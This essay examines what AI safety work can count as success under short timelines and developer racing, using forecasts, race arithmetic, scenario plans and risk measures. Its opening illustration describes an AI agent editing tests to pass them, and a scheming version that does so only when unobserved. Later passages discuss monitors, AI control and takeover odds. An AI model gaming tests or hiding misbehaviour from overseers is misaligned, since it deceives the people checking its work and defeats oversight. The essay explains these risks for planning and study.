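# Defining success for AI safety work when timelines are short and developers are racing

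## Short timelines, racing and why they change what safety work can aim for

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially harm their makers never intended. Its researchers work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. They study how to train systems to pursue the aims people give them, how to detect systems that don't, and how to judge whether a system is safe enough to use. The field has long had a simple picture of success, in which developers would show that a powerful system was safe before building it, however long that took.

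Short timelines and racing make the picture hard to keep. Short timelines are the expectation that AI able to do the work of top AI researchers will arrive within a few years. Racing is when developers or states push AI forward quickly because they fear a rival will get there first. People who accept that both conditions may hold disagree about what safety work should aim for instead. Some think modest goals can succeed, while others think such goals give up too much and too early.

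### Four terms and the older ideal

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to write software and rewards it whenever its code passes a set of tests. The agent learns to edit the tests. The company wanted working programs, but it got an agent that aims only to pass tests. This is an example of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. This case is easy to spot because anyone who opens the test files can see the edits.

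Now suppose the agent can tell when people are reading its work, and edits the tests only when they aren't. This is scheming, in which a misaligned system hides its aims so that it can act on them later. Scheming makes good behaviour in trials weaker evidence of honesty, because an honest agent and a scheming one can produce the same clean record. To tell them apart, the company would need other evidence, perhaps from the system's internal workings, and researchers have no fully reliable way to get it.

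The company could have a second model review every change, which might make the agent a fifth slower, and it could study the agent for three months before release. The lost speed and the three months are a safety tax, the extra time, extra money or lost performance that comes from making a system safe. Whether the company can accept the tax depends on its lead time, the number of months the front developer is ahead of its rivals. If the nearest rival will have an equally good agent in six months, the company can study its agent for three months and still release first.

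The older ideal sets no limit on the tax. Drug regulators apply a similar principle when they bar a company from selling a drug until it has shown the drug is safe, however long the trials take. Nobody can apply the principle quite literally to AI, since nobody can test a system that does not exist yet. In practice, developers would move to more capable systems in small steps, studying each system until they understood it and moving on only when they had good grounds to think the next one safe. This assumes a developer willing to stop, and rivals who would stop too or governments that would make them.

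### Timelines in late 2026

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published two pieces of evidence that led many forecasters to change their estimates of how much time is left. The first is how fast models' "time horizon" is growing. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives models the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. Another year of the same trend would take them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

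METR's time horizon trend looks robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the numbers while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizon estimates were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a little over four months of progress. The doubling time could also be off if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

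A more serious doubt is whether the test tasks resemble the work that matters. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid labour, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting an algorithm score it. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

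*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism of the extrapolations, comparing them with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the two companies. At a success rate of 80%, horizons inferred from the models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If real-world horizons grew as fast as METR's, gaps of that size would put them about a year and a half behind. Naam argues that they grow more slowly and that the gap is widening, in which case the delay could be much longer.

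METR's second piece of evidence comes from inside a leading company and points the other way. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities there are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust, and even those who saw the evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way.

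Forecasters reacted quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, had put even odds on full automation of that research by the end of 2028. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues moved the date earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Keeping only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027, while extrapolating the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028. Several of their methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

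The same forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, also moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026 (*a visualization of changing agi timelines*). *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November 2026 was under 4%. A surprise of that size is a reason both to update and to question how well anyone's model describes the process.

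*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives dates that look much later, with medians of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Those dates are for a broader milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and they assume that it comes this century. The panel also answered before METR's November findings. It gave much earlier dates on narrower questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

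The different milestones explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, while the panel dated a similar milestone two decades later. The two camps disagree about whether automated AI research would lead quickly to everything else or would be slowed by the messy, hard-to-check work that models still do badly.

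Mowshowitz is somewhere between them. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it fails when the crucial events come later. That advice is sensible whichever forecast turns out right. Short timelines are unproven, but the evidence for them is strong enough that safety work which becomes useful only in the 2040s has a serious chance of coming too late.

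### The arithmetic of a race

Short timelines alone would leave the older ideal standing if the front developer could simply stop and wait. Racing takes that option away. Let *W* be the months of work that researchers still need before they can show a system of a given strength to be safe, *t* the months until somebody can build it, and *L* the front developer's lead time. If the work goes on at a steady pace, and the front developer spends its whole lead on it, the developer can meet the older ideal without losing first place only when

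*W* ≤ *t* + *L*.

Suppose the work takes five years, so *W* is 60 months. With twenty years to go, the researchers would finish in time even with no lead. With eighteen months to go and a six-month lead, they would be three years short. Nobody knows the true value of *W*, and much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about it. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027.

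The lead is less solid than it looks, too. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and maybe the model itself, which would cut a lead of many months to almost nothing. Faster research has a similar effect if rivals share in it, because a gap that once took six months to close takes three at double speed. (If only the front developer gets the speed-up, its lead grows.)

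AI could also speed up the safety work, so that *W* shrinks along with *t*. This is the main hope of people who expect AI to help solve the problem it creates, but the finding about judgment gives reason to doubt it. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and much safety work can't be checked that way. Designing evaluations is a safety task, and METR's staff found nothing useful in AI's work on it. That is only one test, but as things stand AI may well shorten *t* faster than it shortens *W*.

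Then there is the question of whether a developer would spend its lead on safety at all. Take two developers who are level with each other, and some invented numbers. A careful developer's system has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe for everyone, and a hurried one's has a 30% chance. If only one of them hurries, it finishes first; otherwise each has an even chance. Each developer values a safe win of its own at 100, a safe win by the rival at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. One developer's expected scores are then:

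| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 57 | 14 |
| **Hurry** | 70 | 42 |

Hurrying scores higher whatever the rival does. So both hurry, and both get 42 when they could have had 57.

The result depends heavily on how bad a rival's victory seems. If a developer values that outcome at 80 instead of 20, mutual care is worth about 86 to it and hurrying while the rival is careful is worth 70, so a developer that trusted its rival would stay careful. But one that expected its rival to hurry would hurry too, because hurrying would then be worth 63 and care only 56. Two developers that both prefer to go slowly can therefore end up racing because neither believes the other does. The model leaves out some things that help, such as regulators and customers who will pay for a more reliable product. It also leaves out talks between the developers, the obvious remedy for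 distrust.

Spending money on safety, like spending time on it, can slow a developer down, because processors running safety experiments are not training the next model. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, an essay on planning for short timelines, contrasts a company that gives safety 0.1% of its computing power with one that gives it 25%, and suggests that this difference could greatly affect whether the safety work succeeds. The essay also lists trailing companies as a source of competitive pressure on the leader, and warns that pausing will get harder as the race intensifies.

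If the inequality does not hold, safety work can aim either to change the terms on the right-hand side or to ask for less on the left. The *AI 2040* scenario does the first, with the United States and China agreeing to slow down. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* does the second. It argues that while humans still do most of the research, the priority should be to find safe ways to delegate it to AI agents very quickly, and that the main reason for safety research is to control those early agents. This is a much smaller task than showing that a superintelligence is safe. The essay's author has since moved the expected arrival of human-level AI from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029, but still stands by the recommendations.

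Safety work may only have time to achieve a less ambitious goal, but developers in a hurry would also like that to be true. The companies hold the best evidence on how little time remains. Anthropic, which revised its safety policy in February 2026 with competition in view, told METR that its redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The race therefore makes the older ideal look out of reach and also keeps outsiders from checking whether it is. It remains unclear what should count as success if that ideal is out of reach, and who decides that it is.

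## Writing down the assumptions of a pessimistic world

To help people choose between plans, a pessimistic assumption must be specific enough to rule out at least one of them. For example, "the leading company will delay a release by three months at most" rules out every plan that needs a four-month delay. "Things look bad" is too vague, because somebody who wants five years to work out a theory of safe AI can agree with it, and so can somebody who wants monitoring software running next month.

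### Six variables

The inequality for a race already contains two of the numbers a scenario needs: the time left until somebody can build the system, and the front developer's lead time. It leaves out the delay that the developer will accept, which can be much shorter than the lead. A company nine months ahead may be willing to spend only three of them. If *D* is the accepted delay in months, researchers finish in time only when

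*W* ≤ *t* + min(*L*, *D*),

where min means the smaller of the two. A long lead does nothing if the developer won't spend it. Patience has a limit too, since a developer that waits longer than its lead will see a rival build the system first.

The inequality covers only whether the knowledge exists in time, so it leaves out competence. A company with a sound method can still implement it badly. Government involvement can range from none to domestic rules to a treaty with inspections, and it can change the lead and the accepted delay for every developer at once. The last variable is how hard alignment is, which largely determines *W*.

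Six variables with three possible values each make 729 worlds, far too many to plan for. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) narrowed the possibilities to five, partly by morphological analysis, which lists the values each variable can take and discards combinations that contradict each other. Governments do similar work. For example, the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios the office first wrote for policymakers in 2023.

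Whether a variable is a fixed condition or a choice also depends on whose plan it is. An engineer at an AI company has to take the government's policy as given, while a senator can try to change it.

### Little time and familiar tools

An easy way to fill in several variables at once is to assume they keep their present values. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. In one version, companies build it soon, with their current methods.

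Karnofsky wanted to know how serious the threat from misaligned AI was, but found this hard to answer about a technology that might be decades away. A nearcast makes the question easier by assuming, rather than forecasting, when and how the technology is developed. The answer then applies only to a world where those assumptions hold.

One of Karnofsky's nearcasts follows an invented company, Magma, which has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It then has between six months and two years to set up special protections before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. Magma can cause a catastrophe by deploying a system that turns out to be misaligned, or allow one by holding back while somebody less careful goes ahead. Because it knows roughly how long it has, Magma can at least start to compare the two dangers, which it couldn't do with only a vague reference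 to "competitive pressure".

Nearcasting's weakness is that the world may change a great deal before the important moment. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes two paths, and nearcasting suits the first much better. In the first, AI speeds up AI research quietly inside a few companies. Very capable systems then arrive while governments still look much as they do now, and preparing to automate safety research becomes especially important. In the second, AI transforms the economy first. AI is then a much bigger political issue by the time very capable systems arrive, and governments may be struggling to keep up with changes in industry.

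Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, also draws heavily on present conditions. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Hobbhahn imagines a company that believes it will build human-level AI by 2027, meaning AI that can replace a top researcher at an AI company. The company promises to carry out whatever safety plan it is given, but it won't accept a delay of more than three months.

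In the meantime, researchers make no major breakthrough in interpretability (working out what a model is doing from its internal workings) or in supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, so they have to rely on better versions of their current tools. Governments may turn some voluntary commitments into law and require outside audits, but they sign no major treaty. AI systems remain broadly similar in kind to today's, although their written reasoning may stop being readable.

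Those assumptions are pessimistic about time and science, but Hobbhahn is fairly optimistic about people. The plan also needs leaders who can be trusted to use their first very capable AI for safety research, and no war that pulls the project away from that work. Its two minimum goals are to keep the model from being stolen and to make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up research isn't scheming successfully. Achieving both would not help much if the company's leaders then used that AI only to race.

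Writing the assumptions down also shows which ones conflict. Hobbhahn's further conditions include "sufficiently good international AI governance", which is hard to reconcile with the absence of any major treaty. The plan also asks companies to accept up to twice the cost in ordinary uses, and up to five times in high-stakes ones, if that keeps a model's reasoning readable. Hobbhahn points out that a company that refuses to pause for more than three months might well refuse to pay that too.

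Scenarios also go out of date. Hobbhahn was writing with two or three years to go, and if 2027 is still right, about one is left. Any step that needed two years of preparation should be nearly finished by now, and if nobody has started it, the plan needs a different step. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that plans should account for that uncertainty. That is a good reason to write several scenarios, but each still needs a date.

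### How much developers and governments will do

Hobbhahn imagines a company that does what it is told, within limits. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) asks what happens when companies don't. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He distinguishes four regimes by their level of political will, meaning how much companies and governments will sacrifice to reduce AI risk.

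The most careful is the "safety case" regime, which requires a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level in a stated use. If every developer were this cautious, the total risk from AI would be minimal, but Shlegeris thinks competition will probably keep companies from holding themselves to that standard. A "rushed reasonable developer" means well but is in too much of a hurry to apply safety measures carefully. A "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. Shlegeris's main example is a company where only ten employees worry seriously about misalignment. In an "existential war", the side using the AI is fighting for its existence and regards defeat as no better than an AI takeover, so it has reason to accept far more risk from its own systems.

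These definitions don't depend on how hard alignment is. The same model, with the same hidden flaws, could appear in any of the four regimes, which differ in what people could do about those flaws. The word "unreasonable" also covers two different problems. A company that is willing to act safely but does it badly needs better tools and outside help, while one that has the skill but not the will needs pressure, or safety measures that require so little that it has no reason to object.

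The advice also depends on lead time. If one careless company is clearly ahead, Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can adopt over reducing the risk from their own systems. If several companies are level and only some are careless, the worried staff at a careless one should concentrate on keeping their employer from causing a catastrophe, and can leave research for the common good to people at better-run companies.

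Shlegeris worries that too much planning assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead. Governments barely figure in the four regimes, but they are central to *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*. Its main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments step in. The project compares Plan A with four other courses.

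| Plan | What happens | Time from AI that automates coding to AI able to take over | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify | About 6 years | 3–15% |
| **B** | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the longer lead on safety | About 2–3 years | 8–15% |
| **C** | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 10–20% |
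| **D** | Developers race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety | About 1 year | 25–50% |
| **S** | Governments halt progress at the frontier for at least a few years | No estimate | No separate estimate |

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports these figures from a comparison by Lifland, one of the scenario's authors. The times are Lifland's own medians, and the odds are the range across five authors. Lifland has little confidence in the exact estimates. Under another plan, Plan C+, domestic regulation stretches the period to about a year and a half, and the authors give that an 8–25% chance. Plan C adds only about a month to Plan D, which suggests, even if the figures are rough guesses, that a company can do little alone.

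Shlegeris's complaint also applies to Plan C. The plan assumes that a responsible company is in front, that rivals will overtake it within 1 to 12 months, and that its leaders are willing to slow down for several months, although their instinct is to carry on. But that range covers quite different worlds. A company with a twelve-month lead can pause for three months and still be comfortably ahead, while one with a one-month lead would lose first place after four weeks. Plan C can be used to test a plan only once somebody specifies the length of the lead.

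The lettered plans describe choices as well as possible worlds. A US president could choose Plan A over Plan D, but a safety team inside a company mostly has to work under whichever plan it gets. All five authors rate Plan D as the most likely, so such a team has good reason to plan for D even if it would much prefer A.

The dates have moved as well. In *AI 2040*, the United States chooses its course in 2029, after an election dominated by AI, and in the racing version a superhuman AI researcher appears in 2030. But Hamamoto reports that in September 2026 Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told a US Senate subcommittee there was about an even chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. If that happens, the scenario's 2029 decision would come too late. A government could act earlier, but it would have to find the political will without that election.

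### How hard alignment is

A careful developer with plenty of time can still fail if the safety problem is hard enough. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) separates three scenarios by the difficulty of the problem alone and describes a different role for the company in each.

In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely enough to align advanced AI. These include training on human ratings and Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", which trains a model using written principles. Catastrophe from a safety failure is then very unlikely, and the main risks are misuse and upheaval from automation and shifts in international power. Safety researchers could help make AI useful sooner and advise policymakers on the upheaval.

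In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic's job would be to find safe ways to train powerful systems and to spread those methods. The difficulty varies widely even within this scenario. At the easier end, researchers make steady progress by improving techniques like Constitutional AI, while at the harder end the best hope is to understand models' internal workings in detail.

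In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Safety researchers then need to produce convincing evidence of this and warn the world. In a slightly less hopeless version, the world halts AI progress while safety research continues. In both versions, warnings work only if governments and companies act on them, which depends on political will that Anthropic's three scenarios don't specify.

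Anthropic also warns that a pessimistic world might look optimistic until somebody builds very powerful AI. Weak systems may behave well because they are easy to supervise, or because they can't yet do anything worth hiding. The company concludes that people should act as though they may be in a pessimistic world until they have enough evidence that they aren't. This rule is sensible but demanding, because good behavior so far can't rule out scheming.

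*Different senses of alignment by default* offers a finer scale. At its level of "tractable alignment", ordinary business practice would not produce aligned AI, but targeted research, plausible regulation and unusually concerned staff at AI companies together could. This definition depends partly on how much effort people will realistically make, so the same problem could count as tractable in a cautious society but not in a careless one. For planning, it is better to use *W* for the work the problem needs and the other variables for how much of that work people will do and use.

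People who largely agree about the politics can disagree widely about how hard alignment is. According to Hamamoto, two of *AI 2040*'s authors, Larsen and Kokotajlo, put the chance of a misaligned takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%. Lifland and Dean say about 50%, Halstead about a third and Greenblatt about 20%. All six are judging the same plan, so much of the gap probably comes from how hard they think alignment is, though some may come from how competent they imagine the company to be.

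Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* is pessimistic about how much people will do about AI risk, but less so about how hard the problem is. It assumes essentially no growth in the size or influence of the groups working on catastrophic risk from misaligned AI. Karnofsky still sees a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover in that world, which would be hard to believe if alignment were nearly impossible but makes sense if a modest amount of work might be enough.

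Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* records reactions to *AI 2040* that divide along the same variables. Many critics think superintelligence isn't coming any time soon, so they see no reason to slow down. Others doubt that the American or Chinese government would agree to a slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, has a technical objection. Soares expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers, and hopes Plan A would instead produce enough evidence to move world leaders to Plan S. Soares's objection would remain even if China signed a deal, so arguments about whether China would sign can't settle it.

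### Two bad worlds compared

Suppose two worlds each have one year left. In the hard world, people are careful but alignment is very difficult. In the careless world, alignment is fairly easy but the leading company doesn't care much about it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Hard world | Careless world |
|---|---|---|
| **Time left (*t*)** | 12 months | 12 months |
| **Lead time (*L*)** | 9 months | 1 month |
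| **Delay the developer will accept (*D*)** | 6 months | None |
| **Competence** | High | Low |
| **Government** | Worried and ready to negotiate | Uninvolved |
| **Safety work still needed (*W*)** | 60 months | 10 months |

In the hard world, researchers have 12 + 6 = 18 months for 60 months of work, so they will be three and a half years short even if the company does everything it has agreed to do. A better-run company would hardly change that. The most useful goal is a much longer delay than any company can provide by itself, and the government in this world might listen to good evidence that such a delay is needed.

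In the careless world, the researchers finish with two months to spare, but the company might ignore their method or install it badly. The researchers should aim to make the method so cheap and simple that even a company with little interest in safety will use it correctly. A campaign for a treaty would be unlikely to succeed within a year, and the researchers don't need more time anyway.

Two plans show the difference. The first is a six-month pause by the leading company. In the hard world the company would agree to it, but the pause would still leave most of the work undone. In the careless world the company would refuse. The second is a monitoring system that uses 1% of the company's computing power and doesn't disrupt anyone's work. The company might install it in either world. In the careless world it could prevent serious harm while the company adopts the finished method. In the hard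 world it might catch early systems misbehaving, but nobody would have good reason to rely on it once the systems became much more capable.

If both worlds had seven years instead of one, the hard world would have 84 + 6 = 90 months for the same 60 months of work. The researchers would finish two and a half years early, and the older ideal of proving a system safe before building it would be feasible again. In the careless world, the research would have been ready anyway, so the extra time would help only if people used it to change the company or to pass laws that make the company change.

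People who wrongly believe they are in the hard world may spend their year campaigning for a halt while a workable method goes unused. People who wrongly believe they are in the careless world may install the monitor, see no alarms and move on to systems they can't control. The second mistake is worse because it may be impossible to reverse. It is also easy to make if Anthropic is right that a hard world can look like an easy one until very late. Whoever fills in *W* should therefore also write down what evidence would make them raise it, and decide in advance what they would then stop doing.

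## Choosing a measure of success

A monitor that uses 1% of a company's computing power can look valuable or wasteful, depending on the measure of success. Suppose a company's new model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, the monitor halves that risk, and rivals' models together have an independent 20% chance of causing one. With these invented numbers, five common measures give the following results.

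| Measure | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of avoiding catastrophe** | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| **Log odds of avoiding it** | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| **Company's own risk, against a ceiling of 1%** | 4% (fails) | 2% (fails) |
| **Risk added to what rivals would cause anyway** | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| **Severity of a catastrophe, if one happens** | Unchanged | Unchanged |

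A regulator enforcing the ceiling would record a failure in both columns. The company could truthfully announce that it had halved the risk it adds. Someone who cares only about survival would see a gain of 1.6 percentage points. All three are correct, but a team that picks its measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes its work look good.

The probability of avoiding catastrophe is the closest of the five measures to what most people ultimately want, and it counts anything that helps, whoever does it. But nobody can measure it. Estimates of takeover risk under *AI 2040*'s Plan C differ by about 50 points, so a gain of 1.6 points would be too small to detect. Someone who thinks survival is very unlikely would also see nearly all work as worthless by this measure.

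### Ceilings, comparisons and severity

An absolute ceiling is a level of risk that a developer may not exceed, whatever its rivals do. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers committed to defining when a severe risk becomes intolerable. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the definitions so far are largely qualitative or based on what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly reports that while risk managers traditionally look at how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, AI companies mostly set capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards). Such a threshold determines when a company should add protection, but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

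Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to turn these thresholds into numbers that outsiders could check. For each way of misusing a model, they calculate

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. If AI raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,500 and the success rate from 2% to 3%, and each success costs $1 million, expected harm rises from $20 million to $45 million. AI is responsible for the extra $25 million.

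The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They offer their cyber calibration only as an illustration. For biological weapons, they find too little evidence to defend any number. For automated AI research, which bears most directly on misalignment, they propose watching for a jump in the rate of AI progress instead of using expected harm. If a company put its takeover risk at 0.8%, that figure would be a judgment, even though it looks precise.

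Even if it could be measured, a ceiling on risk would be an incomplete measure of success. Under a 1% limit, cutting a risk from 30% to 2% doesn't count as progress, and neither does cutting it from 0.9% to 0.1%. A company that abandons a project meets the limit even if a reckless rival then builds the same thing. The ceiling's main advantage is that it doesn't rise when rivals behave badly.

One measure that accounts for rivals is marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to what rivals would cause anyway. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI policy research centre GovAI, uses the term more broadly, for the difference from any chosen baseline, such as a world where an attacker has no AI model. GovAI considers such comparisons generally sensible and easier to make than estimates of total risk. For example, researchers can give two groups the same task, let only one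 use the model, and see how much better that group does.

Measured success depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise describes developers as choosing between fixed historical standards and marginal assessments.

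Suppose each new model adds 2 points of risk, and a company's policy allows an increase of 3. The second release would fail if compared with 2023 models, but if each release is compared with the latest models, they all pass, and by the tenth the total has risen by 20 points. GovAI calls this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" effect. It also points out that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless product can add to the damage from the first.

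Marginal risk also falls as the rest of the world gets more dangerous. If the rivals in the table had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 20%, the company with the 4% model would add only 0.4 points, although its model would be just as dangerous as before. A company might treat such a small figure as a reason to proceed even when the risk it adds is unacceptable. *marginal risk is bs*, a critique from April 2026, notes that with only three to ten frontier developers, a naive estimate of one developer's marginal risk is only three to ten times lower than the total. If the total is far above what anyone should accept, a tenth of it may also be too high.

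Severity measures how bad an outcome would be, so work that helps after prevention has failed also counts. It also distinguishes between recoverable disasters, extinction and outcomes worse than extinction, which a single probability of "catastrophe" lumps together. California and New York already have laws with a rough severity threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that these laws cover risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is low enough to include disasters well short of extinction, but it puts an accident that kills 60 people in the same class as one that kills everybody.

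Expected harm accounts for both severity and likelihood by multiplying them. But it treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people the same as 8,000 certain deaths, although humanity could recover from 8,000 deaths and not from 8 billion. Measuring severity alone gives a team credit for making failures milder but not for preventing them.

### The logistic success curve

If *p* is the probability of success, the odds are *p*/(1−*p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. Even odds give a log odds of zero, and worse odds give a negative number. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is a bit, and each extra bit doubles the odds. One bit raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 1% chance only to just under 2%.

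Plotting probability against log odds gives the logistic curve. With natural logarithms, as in the tables here, its formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)),

where *x* is the log odds. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top. A small step in log odds changes the probability about 25 times as much at 50% as it does at 1%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this curve to difficult projects in his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, an investor asks a security expert to help a drone company whose boss doesn't take security seriously. The expert puts the odds against success at a million to one. Tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. A project with a 15% chance is a better use of effort,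 because somebody might raise it to 30% or even 80%.

The expert advises giving up on what can't be saved, which is sensible when there are other projects to help. Using log odds can lead to the opposite choice. The fivefold improvement at the hopeless company adds 2.3 bits, while going from 15% to 30% adds 1.3, so investors who used log odds to divide their time between companies might spend it all on the hopeless one. People who think humanity's chances are tiny are in a different position, because they have no other world to help instead.

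### Death With Dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay announcing MIRI's new "Death With Dignity" strategy. He argues that humanity isn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that survival is now so unlikely that doubling the chance would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He expects people who measure themselves by whether they save the world to find it hard to carry on, so he suggests aiming to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measures dignity by the gain in the log odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit.

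The definition is meant to keep people motivated and honest. A researcher who raises the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% has achieved almost nothing in percentage points, and may well give up or start believing that the chance was higher all along. Counting in bits makes the same work a real achievement, so the researcher doesn't need to pretend. In Yudkowsky's example, interpretability research produces a warning that a company's managers ignore. Everybody still dies, but with more dignity than if nobody had tried to produce a warning.

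Given the date, many readers wondered how much of this was serious. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, answered them in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both endorsed. As far as Bensinger knew, the only jokes were the title, since a belief that doom is likely isn't a strategy, and the final answer in the essay's questions and answers, which pretends that the whole essay is an April Fool's joke. The pessimism and the advice to work for small gains without expecting to survive were sincere. The "0%" loosely meant a very low number.

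Bensinger added that MIRI hadn't given up on reducing the risk and didn't require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. They didn't all share Yudkowsky's outlook, either. In a survey a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who replied put the risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

The essay's most useful advice for planners is its warning against convenient assumptions. Yudkowsky argues that people who make one such assumption rarely stop there. Someone might assume that alignment is easy because their plan works only in that case and everyone dies otherwise. This sounds like good expected-value reasoning, since effort helps only where success is possible. But when they meet another unpleasant fact, they assume that away too, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. Four independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, have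 only a 0.16% chance of all being true. Yudkowsky argues that if this kind of reasoning were ever justified, a person could use it exactly once.

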